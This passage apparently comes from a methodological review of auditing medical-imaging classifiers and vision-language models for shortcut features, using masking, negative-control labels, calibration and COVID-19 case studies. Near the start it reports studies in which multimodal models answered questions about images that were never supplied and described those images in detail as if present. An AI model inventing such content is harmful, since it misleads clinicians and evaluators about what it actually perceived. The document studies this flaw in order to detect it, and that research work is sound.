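Sourget and colleagues took networks trained on full X-rays and tested them on images with part hidden. For all five conditions, the networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. Part of this difference may come from how unfamiliar the images were, since blacking out everything except the lungs changes an X-ray drastically. The networks' internal representations of full images had an average similarity of 0.90 to those of images without lungs, but only 0.76 to those of images with only the lungs, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Scores also rose a lot when the networks saw the whole box around the lungs instead of the exact cut-out, so the area between the lungs and the edges of the box seems to matter, and some of it may be medically relevant.

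A similar problem arises with multimodal models, which take text and images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. They often described the missing images in detail, as if they had been provided.

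How the auditor withholds the image can affect the model's accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Many researchers use this instruction to find questions that models can answer without the image, so they may be missing some.

They also ran the first experiment, training a small language model that could not process images on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it scored higher than every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the questions alone, but this does not show how much the larger models, which had no such training, rely on the same clues.

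In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) show how much the result can depend on what replaces the image. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Qwen3-VL-32B never answered yes when given random noise instead of an X-ray. When given no image, it answered yes to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions without an image. These results provide little evidence about how the models treat a real X-ray.

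One solution is to swap in another patient's X-ray, so that the model still receives a normal input. Lotfinia and colleagues did this twice for each question, once using an X-ray with the same correct answer and once using one with the opposite answer. A perfect model would keep its correct answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

| System | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
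|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so they did not depend on the finding. Qwen and Gemma used the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the finding was reversed.

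Even a swap does not show that a model uses the right part of the image. In the invented hospital, an X-ray with the opposite label would usually come from the other scanner too, so a model that read only the scanner would often change its answer. Replacement images should therefore match the original on features like the scanner. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the cases where both replacements had the same view as the original, the gap between the two kinds of swap narrowed from 23–42 percentage points to 16–34 across the four systems that used the image. The models may have been responding partly to the view, although the smaller set of questions could differ in other ways.

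Covering part of an image also needs a control. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region where radiologists had marked a finding, Gemma changed 29.8% of its correct answers. It changed only 3.0% when a patch of the same size covered the far corner, but 9.6% when the patch covered an anatomically similar place, usually the mirror image of the marked region. The second control is fairer because it covers similar tissue. An auditor who used only the corner patch would overestimate how much the marked region matters.

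### What counts as chance

Unlike AUC, accuracy has no fixed chance level. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, a medical language model that never received an image answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, while answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases. Any constant answer scores 50% on this measure, and the language model scored 49.4% on the questions about whether a finding was present.

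For multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues calculate the chance level by averaging 1/K over all questions, where K is the number of options for each question. Ignoring chance can make a result look worse than it is. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 was right 65.5% of the time with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. But guessing would give 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 45.5 percentage points above chance with images and 23.9 points above chance without them, so it kept about half of its gain over guessing.

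A model can score above chance on partial input without using a shortcut. Wang and colleagues tested 13 open model configurations on medical questions with images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full input, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. The text-only test does not fully meet the first condition for a negative control, because the text often includes the patient's history, which is a legitimate basis for a diagnosis. The options-only test comes much closer, since a list of possible answers should not reveal which one is correct. Guessing would give between 17% and 25% on three of the six datasets. One clue was that, in some questions, the correct answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others.

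Scores near or below chance need checking too. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports two models that scored 21.9% without images on four-option questions, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image, against a chance level of 20%, because it often refused to answer. An auditor should report refusals separately and check how often the model gives each answer. On the *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) benchmark, text-only accuracy was close to chance, and a breakdown by answer explained the remaining accuracy. Medical models such as MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", so they did very well on normal scans and very badly on abnormal ones.

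Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, compares answers to each question with and without its image. In one comparison, for 16.3% of questions, removing the image changed whether the answer was right, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Some researchers remove the questions that models can answer without the image and test on the rest. This makes a benchmark harder to pass by shortcuts, but it also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on about 49% of them. A low text-only score on the remaining questions is therefore partly a result of the selection. On the 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues retained or repaired for their benchmark, text-only accuracy is 5.21%, far below chance.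 This probably reflects a selection process that favoured questions needing the image, and it does not prove that no clues remain in the text.

### Choosing what to hide

The shape of a mask can reveal the diagnosis. Fluid around a lung changes the outline of the visible lung, so a black mask that follows this outline may still show that something is wrong. Sourget and colleagues used rectangular boxes to remove this clue, but a box drawn tightly around an organ still reveals its size. Covering the same area in every image is safer where possible.

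For the pneumonia model, a reasonable procedure would be as follows.

1. Ask a radiologist where pneumonia and its effects can appear on an X-ray, and cover all of it with a box of fixed size and position.
2. Leave everything else in place, including the text and borders. Cropping them out would make the control look clean only because the likely clues had gone.
3. Train a network on the black shapes alone, if they vary between images. If it beats chance, the masks leak information about the label.
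4. Show some covered images to a radiologist. If the radiologist can still diagnose pneumonia, the box is too small.
5. Before looking at any results, choose the chance level and decide how far above it a score must be to count as a warning.
6. Train several new networks on the covered images, then run the hospital's model on the same images. Compare its answers with those it gives when a box of the same size covers something else.

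An auditor who follows all these steps can still miss a spurious feature inside the region that is supposed to matter. Sourget and colleagues found a possible case in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the smaller cup inside it. Networks trained and tested on images with the disc hidden scored close to chance, with an AUC of 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a box. Networks trained on full images scored 0.68, and those that saw only the disc scored 0.78. These scores are roughly what one would expect from networks that use the right part of the image.

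They then changed the mask size for only the healthy eyes or only the eyes with glaucoma. Even the smallest change gave the disc-only networks an AUC of 1.0. The ratio of cup to disc is a sign of glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone is not, so these networks may have learned to use disc size instead of the ratio. The experiment does not confirm this, because enlarging the visible area also reveals some of the surrounding tissue. It also tested networks trained on masked images, so it does not show what a network trained on full photographs would do.

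Contrast and sharpness pose the same problem for X-rays, since they depend on the scanner but affect the lungs as much as the borders. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested datasets for them without hiding any part of the image. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only the alteration, because neither half showed any disease. They then ran this network on COVID-19 datasets to see whether it could separate positive from negative cases.

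They first checked the network itself on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same period. The AUC should be near 0.5 on these images, and across five network designs it ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. They also added a *positive control*, a test with a known effect planted in it. When they altered the contrast or sharpness of only the positive cases, the AUC rose to 1.00. A negative control is much more convincing with a check like this, because otherwise a null result might only mean that the test doesn't work.

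On COVIDx, a public dataset, the networks separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three other datasets, the AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and Zhang and colleagues judged these datasets free of both shortcuts. Some of those values differ from 0.5 by more than sampling error, so it helps to fix the threshold in advance. An ordinary COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. One trained on the Henry Ford data had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three. The COVIDx classifier had clearly learned something that did not transfer, though contrast and sharpness may not be the only differences between its positive and negative images.

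## Negative controls on the label

Covering part of an image cannot expose a shortcut based on contrast, which affects every pixel. The auditor can instead leave the images whole and change the label, using the same training recipe to train a new network on something that should not be predictable from the images. If that network beats chance on patients outside the training data, something other than the intended signal links images and labels in the dataset.

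In epidemiological terms, the new label is a negative-control outcome, like death before the flu season in the vaccine study. It must meet the same two conditions: it has no causal link with what the image shows, and it has the same sources of bias as the real label. We can call it an *impossible label*.

### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose two labels that nobody expects to predict from a knee X-ray: whether a patient avoids refried beans and whether a patient avoids beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites, according to Witherspoon's *Beer, beans, and medicine* (2025). The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an NIH-funded arthritis study in which patients reported their diets when they enrolled.

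The researchers trained a separate ResNet18, a small standard network, for each label. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. They ruled out chance and linked the predictions to other information in the X-rays. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* lists race, gender, the city and the scanner model.

The network could plausibly have used the city to predict beer drinking. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already trained a ResNet18 to recognize the clinical centre from the same collection with more than 95% accuracy. Patients also differed between centres. If people in one city drink more beer, and that city's clinic has its own scanner, a network can predict beer drinking from the way the scanner's images look. The city would then be a confounder in the strict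 sense, and the look of the scanner's images would be the spurious feature.

Hill and colleagues tried to remove such clues, but their own institution, Dartmouth Health, describes the attempts as "only marginally successful" in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. When the researchers took out the manufacturer or the site, the networks picked up other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. An auditor who removes one feature, retrains and sees almost no drop in AUC therefore can't conclude that the first network didn't use it, because the second may have learned a substitute.

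A network could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray, but Hill and colleagues point out that this does not show that a network trained for another task uses the year. Likewise, the beer result does not show that an arthritis model trained on these X-rays uses the features that made the beer prediction possible.

### Does diet leave a trace in the knee?

Beer contains calories, so drinking it could affect the knees through body weight. If drinking changes the joint or the tissue around it, the first condition fails and part of the 0.73 reflects a real signal.

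Some evidence supports such a link. *Beer and wine consumption and risk of knee or hip osteoarthritis* (Muthuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,001 people with severe knee osteoarthritis with 933 who had none. After adjustment for body mass index and several other factors, the odds of knee osteoarthritis were 1.93 times as high among people who had drunk at least 20 half-pints of beer a week as among those who drank no beer (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 2.94). Without adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.14 and its interval included 1.

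Wine showed the opposite pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.48 for seven or more glasses a week, which makes a direct effect of alcohol less likely. Beer and wine drinkers may differ in other ways, such as social class, which Muthuri and colleagues do not list among the adjustments for their two models.

The evidence on beans is weaker. The review *The effects of dietary patterns and food groups on symptomatic osteoarthritis* describes an analysis of the Osteoarthritis Initiative itself, in which pain worsened less in people who ate more fibre, but no single type of fibre had a significant effect. In a second group of patients, those who ate a lot of fibre from nuts and legumes developed symptomatic osteoarthritis less often. The review rates the certainty of its evidence on pain and progression as low or very low.

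A rough calculation suggests that arthritis alone cannot explain the beer result. If a yes-or-no sign has an odds ratio of OR with a label, the highest AUC it can give on its own is √OR / (1 + √OR), which is 0.58 for an odds ratio of 1.93. Even a network that recognized arthritis perfectly would fall far short of 0.73 if it used nothing else. Body weight could still contribute more, since an X-ray may show it through the soft tissue around the joint.

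Sex raises a different problem, because a doctor might accept it as a legitimate basis for predicting arthritis. Men and women have knees of different sizes and, on average, drink different amounts of beer, so knee size can help predict beer drinking even though neither affects the other. The first condition still holds, and the control has correctly detected a non-causal association. But a failed control is not always evidence of a feature that the real model should avoid.

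### Why shuffled labels miss shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers more often test with random labels. They shuffle the real labels among the images, train again, and check that the AUC on held-out images falls to about 0.5. A large network may memorize the shuffled labels of its training images, but that should not help it on new ones. If the network still beats chance on held-out images, information from the test data has probably reached the training process (*leakage*), for example because the same image appears in both sets.

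The whole procedure has to be repeated after each shuffle of the labels. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) includes preprocessing and feature selection in that procedure, and recommends checking for duplicate records if performance on the shuffled labels stays clearly above chance. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) shows how an incomplete rerun can distort the test. Its method uses the labels to divide participants into balanced groups, called folds, for training and testing. Keeping the old folds after shuffling gave an average score of 0.471 and a maximum of 0.821, while creating new folds for each shuffle gave 0.499 and 0.709.

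A clean result from shuffled labels is very weak evidence about shortcuts, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and *everything* in the image. In the running example, suppose the hospital also recorded whether each patient's room faced the car park. This can't be predicted from the lungs, but wards on that side use the portable scanner more often.

| Label | Positive among 1,000 portable images | Positive among 1,000 fixed images | AUC from scanner type alone |
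|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia, shuffled | about 500 | about 500 | about 0.50 |
| Room faces the car park | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |

Shuffling the labels removes their association with the scanner, so a network trained on them would pass this control even if the pneumonia model relied only on the scanner. The room should be impossible to predict from the image, but a network trained to predict it could reach 0.70 because the real room labels keep the associations that the hospital's routines created.

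Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) report the same contrast in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*. They took 36,255 chest X-rays with no recorded abnormality, all from patients under 65, and trained three designs of network to tell public from private insurance. The AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 with the real labels and from 0.48 to 0.51 with randomly assigned ones. The random-label result is evidence against an error in the procedure, but it can't show what the networks used to predict insurance.

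Insurance is doubtful as an impossible label, since poverty can affect the body. A model given only age, race and sex reached at most 0.59, so these don't seem to explain the whole result. Chen and colleagues suspect that physiology contributes, partly because the result was strongest in the dataset from a single site. However, a single hospital can have several scanners and departments, as Mount Sinai did, so equipment could still be responsible.

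Some shuffles preserve part of the data's structure. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used several movement records from each child. The researchers shuffled diagnoses between children but kept the same label on all of a child's records. When they split the data by record, so that the same child could appear in both training and test data, accuracy stayed above chance. The classifier could identify a child from the movements and predict the label it had learned for that child. A collection like the knee X-rays, with about five images per patient, needs to be split by patient for the same reason.

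*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) shuffles labels only among cases that share a value of some recorded variable. In the pneumonia data this would mean shuffling portable and fixed images separately. There would still be 800 positive labels among the portable images, though not on the same patients, and a network could reach 0.80 from the scanner alone. Some of the same researchers later showed in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) that the method measures the variable's contribution correctly only when that variable accounts for the entire association between inputs and labels. The method also requires the auditor to have recorded the variable, whereas an impossible label can expose one that nobody has thought of.

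Finance has a similar pair of tests. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, runs a complete trading procedure on unpredictable artificial returns, which corresponds to shuffling, and on placebos that contain a predictable pattern of no economic value. In one placebo, recorded prices bounce between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. A procedure can pass the first test and fail the second.

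### Using the finished model

The auditor can test the hospital's own model, and not just the dataset, by checking whether the unchanged model's flags are associated with the impossible label among patients with the same diagnosis.

Suppose the direction a patient's room faces is related to the scanner used and, among patients scanned on the same scanner, to nothing else. Of the patients without pneumonia, 380 would have a room facing the car park, and the model would flag 82 of them, or 22%. It would flag 58 of the other 620, or 9%. The direction a room faces cannot affect the lungs, so the model's false alarms must be associated with something that differs between the wards. That could be the scanner or, if one side of the building also housed sicker patients, severity.

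Comparing patients with the same diagnosis is important because even a perfect model would flag more patients on the car-park side, where pneumonia is more common in this example (62% against 38%).

*Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* applied five models, each trained to detect a particular heart condition, to one heart trace (ECG) from each of 233,689 people. Each model's score was associated with its own condition, but about as strongly, or more so, with many others. A model that predicted sex served as a negative control and did not show this pattern. The finding suggests that the five models detect something broader than the conditions they were trained to find. It is not evidence of a spurious feature, because other heart diseases can also change an ECG.

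### Calibration with many impossible labels

The results for beans and beer differed by 0.10, so a single impossible label is a poor guide to how much bias to expect. Epidemiologists have a method for using many controls at once. In *Method Validity*, Schuemie recommends 50 to 100 controls and describes how to compare the main result with them.

Many epidemiologists want each control to have the same confounders as the real outcome. Schuemie considers this unrealistic, because nobody knows all the confounders and a control that matched them exactly probably wouldn't exist. He instead uses a large and varied set of controls, which he hopes covers the kinds of bias that affect the main result. The controls still need some potential for bias, and they should be fairly independent, so the set should not include both "ingrown nail" and "ingrown nail of foot".

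The method treats each control's result as the true value plus a systematic bias plus sampling error. The biases are assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which the analyst estimates from the controls. A new result is then compared with this distribution, and not with zero bias:

z = (result − average result for the controls) / √(σ² + τ²)

Here τ is the standard error of the new result. Schuemie applies the formula to the logarithms of risk ratios and similar measures, but an auditor can adapt it to AUCs.

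Suppose researchers at the invented hospital report that chest X-rays reveal early kidney disease, with an AUC of 0.66 and a standard error of 0.02. An auditor applies their method to 60 impossible labels. The average AUC is 0.58, with a systematic spread of 0.04.

| Comparison | Calculation | z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against chance | (0.66 − 0.50) / 0.02 | 8.0 | far below 0.001 |
| Against the impossible labels | (0.66 − 0.58) / √(0.04² + 0.02²) | 1.8 | 0.07 |

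The kidney result is only moderately unusual compared with results for labels that an X-ray cannot reveal, although it looks overwhelming compared with chance. The one-sided p-value, the version Schuemie gives, would be about 0.04, so the auditor has to choose between the one-sided and two-sided p-values before seeing the results.

The systematic spread is smaller than the raw spread of the 60 AUCs, which also includes sampling error. If each control had a standard error of 0.02, the raw standard deviation would be about 0.045. More patients would reduce the sampling error but not the systematic spread, so an AUC of 0.66 would give a z of only 2.0 even with unlimited data. To make a stronger case, the researchers would have to reduce the bias or find a signal that is larger relative to it.

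The calculation also assumes that the biases are *exchangeable* across labels. Before seeing the results, the auditor must have no reason to expect the bias for kidney disease to be larger or smaller than the bias for a typical impossible label. This assumption is often doubtful. Staff choose the scanner according to how ill a patient is, so a serious disease will probably be more strongly linked to the scanner than a preference for beans is. Calibrating with dietary labels would then underestimate the bias and make the calibrated p-value too small. The problem is obvious for the pneumonia model, because the scanner alone gives an AUC of 0.80.

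Bots and colleagues accept calibration as a legitimate use of negative controls but note that it works best when the controls share the main result's sources of bias. That weakens the argument that a large number of controls can replace careful matching. They also warn that calibration makes real effects easier to miss. In the kidney example, an AUC of 0.66 could reflect a real sign of disease that the test is too weak to confirm.

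There is some evidence that calibration helps in practice. Schuemie cites a study of depression treatments in several databases, in which calibration raised the share of estimates showing little disagreement between databases beyond chance from 58% to 83%. Part of this improvement is automatic, though, because calibration usually widens the confidence intervals, which makes disagreement look more like chance.

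Subtracting the average bias to report a corrected AUC of 0.58 for kidney disease would be unjustified, because the bias in a control need not have the same size or even the same direction as the bias in the main result. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) reject this kind of reasoning in *Negative controls*.

### Planting a known effect

If every impossible label gives an AUC near 0.5, the auditor needs a positive control, like the altered contrast and sharpness that Zhang and colleagues used. The auditor could add a faint mark to 30% of the images with a positive impossible label and 10% of those with a negative one. The mark alone would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.60. If the recipe still gives an AUC of 0.5, it would probably miss a natural shortcut of similar strength and visibility.

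Researchers often test methods for finding shortcuts by planting known shortcuts in the training data. *DISCO* (2024) tests its method for text classifiers with decoy patterns, varying how often they appear and how closely they match the label. However, planted shortcuts can be too easy to find. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which Boland and colleagues added red squares and curved lines to images so that the marks matched one class perfectly. The survey notes that the method's performance on natural shortcuts, such as differences between hospitals, remains unknown.

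Epidemiologists plant effects too, because real positive controls are hard to use. Researchers rarely know the exact size of a real effect, and doctors who know about a drug's side effect may try to prevent it. Schuemie therefore starts from a negative control. If some patients developed an ingrown nail while taking a drug that doesn't cause it, adding the same number of simulated cases doubles the risk. The simulated cases must follow the same risk factors as the real ones, or the planted effect will be free of confounding and too easy to estimate. For X-rays, the equivalent would be a mark that is more common on some wards than others, as a natural artifact would be.

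Negative controls can miss errors in recorded labels. These errors often pull an association towards zero, which makes no difference if the true association is already zero. Bots and colleagues suggest that a positive control may work better in such cases.

### What a pass or a failure means

Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that negative controls can lack both specificity and sensitivity. A failed control lacks specificity because selection, measurement error or missing data could have caused the failure instead of confounding. In the hospital, a network that predicts the direction of a patient's room might be using the scanner, the look of very ill patients' lungs, or a pattern left by how staff saved the images, and finding the feature responsible requires a separate search.

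A control can lack sensitivity and pass despite bias, because two biases can cancel out. Suppose the wards facing the car park use the portable scanner more often, but their staff forget to upload many of the portable images. The room and the scanner might then appear unrelated in the archive. If the missing uploads had nothing to do with pneumonia, the scanner would still predict the disease, and the control would have missed that association.

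No finite sample can prove that an association is exactly zero. With 100 positive and 100 negative test images, the AUC of a useless model has a standard error of about 0.04, so a result of 0.50 is compatible with a true value of 0.58. A larger sample narrows the range, but Penning de Vries and Groenwold write that the main result can have a large bias even when the bias in the control is small. The control can also have a large bias when the bias in the main result is small, so a clear failure does not establish that the bias in the main result is large enough to matter.

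These ambiguities let an auditor interpret a result in many ways after seeing it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were trying to address, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the main result's bias. An auditor should write down the following before training anything.

1. **The suspected bias.** Name its source and expected direction, using the causal graph.
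2. **The impossible labels.** Give the reasons for thinking that each one meets the two conditions, and rank them by how convincing those reasons are. If the results conflict, the ranking helps, whereas a simple average could hide biases in opposite directions.
3. **The recipe.** Use the same images, split by patient, and the same amount of tuning for every label. Nikolopoulos shows why the tuning matters: someone who tries 100 unrelated strategies and keeps the most extreme result should expect it to lie nearly three standard errors from zero even if none of them works.
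4. **The null result.** State a range, such as an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, and require the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. Check that the test set is large enough to make this possible, especially for rare labels.
5. **The calibration.** Decide whether to use it, how many labels it needs, whether the p-value is one-sided or two-sided, and why the biases should be exchangeable.
6. **The positive control.** Specify how strong the planted effect is and what the recipe must score to pass.
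7. **The consequences.** Say what a failure will lead to, such as a search for the feature or a halt to deployment, and which further tests a pass will not replace.

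## Searching for the feature responsible

After a negative control fails, several machine-learning methods can propose features that might be responsible, but the auditor still has to test each one separately.

### Clustering heatmaps

A heatmap gives every pixel a score for its contribution to a prediction. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed these scores by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

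R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i in the layer below to neuron j. The formula divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output.

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore sorted them automatically, with a method they call spectral relevance analysis:

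1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how distinct the groups are. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
5. Look at some images from each group.

They applied this to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 images, using an older kind of classifier. It produced four groups. In one the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two it relied on a source tag in the corner of the photograph, which about a fifth of the horse images had. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed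 to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.)

They had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the clustering mainly confirmed it. The clustering result for a deep network trained on the same task is more impressive, because a manual check of the heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed it. Clustering exposed a group of aeroplane images that the network recognized partly by the padding at the image border, which was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

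The method works best when a cue stays in one place, because the heatmaps then look alike. Cajas and colleagues give heart monitor wires on chest X-rays as a harder case, since the wires look different from patient to patient. For cues that have no location, such as contrast, *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a method that removes one frequency band at a time from the images, from broad shapes to fine detail, and checks whether performance changes.

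### Grouping the errors

When a model relies on a shortcut, its mistakes follow a pattern. The hypothetical pneumonia model makes 140 false alarms, and 100 of them (71%) are on images from the portable scanner, which took only 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Of the 120 cases it misses, 80 are on images from the fixed scanner. An auditor who didn't know which scanner took each image could group similar false alarms together and might then notice the portable scanner's text on most of them.

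GEORGE and Domino, two earlier methods that Cajas and colleagues describe, automate this. They cluster a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each image inside the network, to find hidden subgroups of images on which the model makes systematic errors. But the images in such a subgroup may share a legitimate difficulty, such as lungs that are hard to read, rather than a spurious feature.

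*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) extends this idea. If a network labels a landbird as a waterbird, it must be detecting something in the picture that it also detects in pictures of real waterbirds, and this shared feature is not what makes a bird a waterbird.

The method starts with images from outside the training data, because the network gets most of its training images right. For each class, it collects images that the network correctly assigns to the class and images that it wrongly assigns there. It then looks for a small number of directions in the embedding, the columns of a matrix A. Projecting an embedding v onto them gives

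s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

The search favours directions for which s stays close to v and still produces the same prediction on its own. Zheng and colleagues then retrain the network's last layer so that its error is low on the full embeddings and high on the projections.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before | After | Average accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
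| CelebA (hair colour in photographs of faces) | 45.6% | 83.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 22.0% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 79.0% |

These are large gains for the worst-served groups, although average accuracy on the X-rays fell by almost 12 points. The gains are weaker evidence that the method found the right features, because retraining still helped on CheXpert when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones. The directions also have no names, so an auditor would have to look at the images that score highest on each one and guess what they have in common.

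### Examples that are too easy

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, in which a network learns the spurious input first, suggests another approach. A weak network, or one whose training stops early, may have learned little except the shortcut. In the pneumonia data, such a network might learn only to associate portable scanners with pneumonia. It would classify 1,600 images correctly and 400 incorrectly. Every pneumonia image it got right would come from a portable scanner, and every one it got wrong would come from a fixed scanner. Someone who compared the two groups would have a good chance of noticing the difference in scanners.

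*Bias in the Shadows* traces this idea to Nam and colleagues, who trained an auxiliary network to pick out the examples that a shortcut solves. SPARE, a similar method, clusters examples early in training. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) instead look inside a trained network to locate the layers where a shortcut appears. They use *prediction depth*, which measures how early in the network's layers the final answer is settled. In their experiments, prediction depth correlated with the shortcut's visual complexity and with how much the network relied on it.

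An example can be easy without involving a shortcut, such as a lung with a large, obvious shadow. A subtle shortcut may also be too hard for the weak network to learn. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues includes JTT, an earlier method that retrains a network with more emphasis on the examples it first got wrong. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 60.4% on CheXpert but lowered it from 45.6% to 40.6% on CelebA.

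### Separating features with generative models

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) search the dataset without examining any classifier. They train a network to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuild the image from them, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to be independent. Ideally, each number then represents a single feature, such as brightness or position. They rank the numbers by how much each differs between classes. For the top few, they vary one number while holding the others fixed and show how the rebuilt image changes to a person, who decides whether the feature is legitimate.

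On each of six datasets, the number that carried the spurious feature ranked in the top three. Most of these shortcuts were already known, which made the person's job easier. The one new shortcut was in a set of lemon photographs, where close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones. The method also exposed the link between hair colour and gender in CelebA, where heatmaps only highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes.

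The features are often only partly separated. In a COVID-19 dataset, changing the number that encoded the patient's position also changed how the lungs looked. Correlated features are hard to separate, and a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label.

In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist examined synthetic X-rays for features that accompany a disease without being part of it, such as a catheter in a patient with pneumonia. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays and found that the same features were common in those too.

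### The COVID-19 audit

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and audited them, using two datasets.

| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
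| II | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

In both datasets, all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so a network could get every answer right by recognizing which collection an image came from. Dataset I was modeled on the data used for the published networks. Dataset II was supposed to be a fairer test because its images came from a single region.

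The networks did well on new images from the dataset used to train them. Those trained on Dataset I lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II, and those trained on Dataset II also did badly on Dataset I. To check other explanations, DeGrave and colleagues tested simpler networks, which had the same problem. Performance also dropped when they tested networks only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so the drop was not just due to infections that leave no trace on an X-ray.

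The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. For a broader search, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

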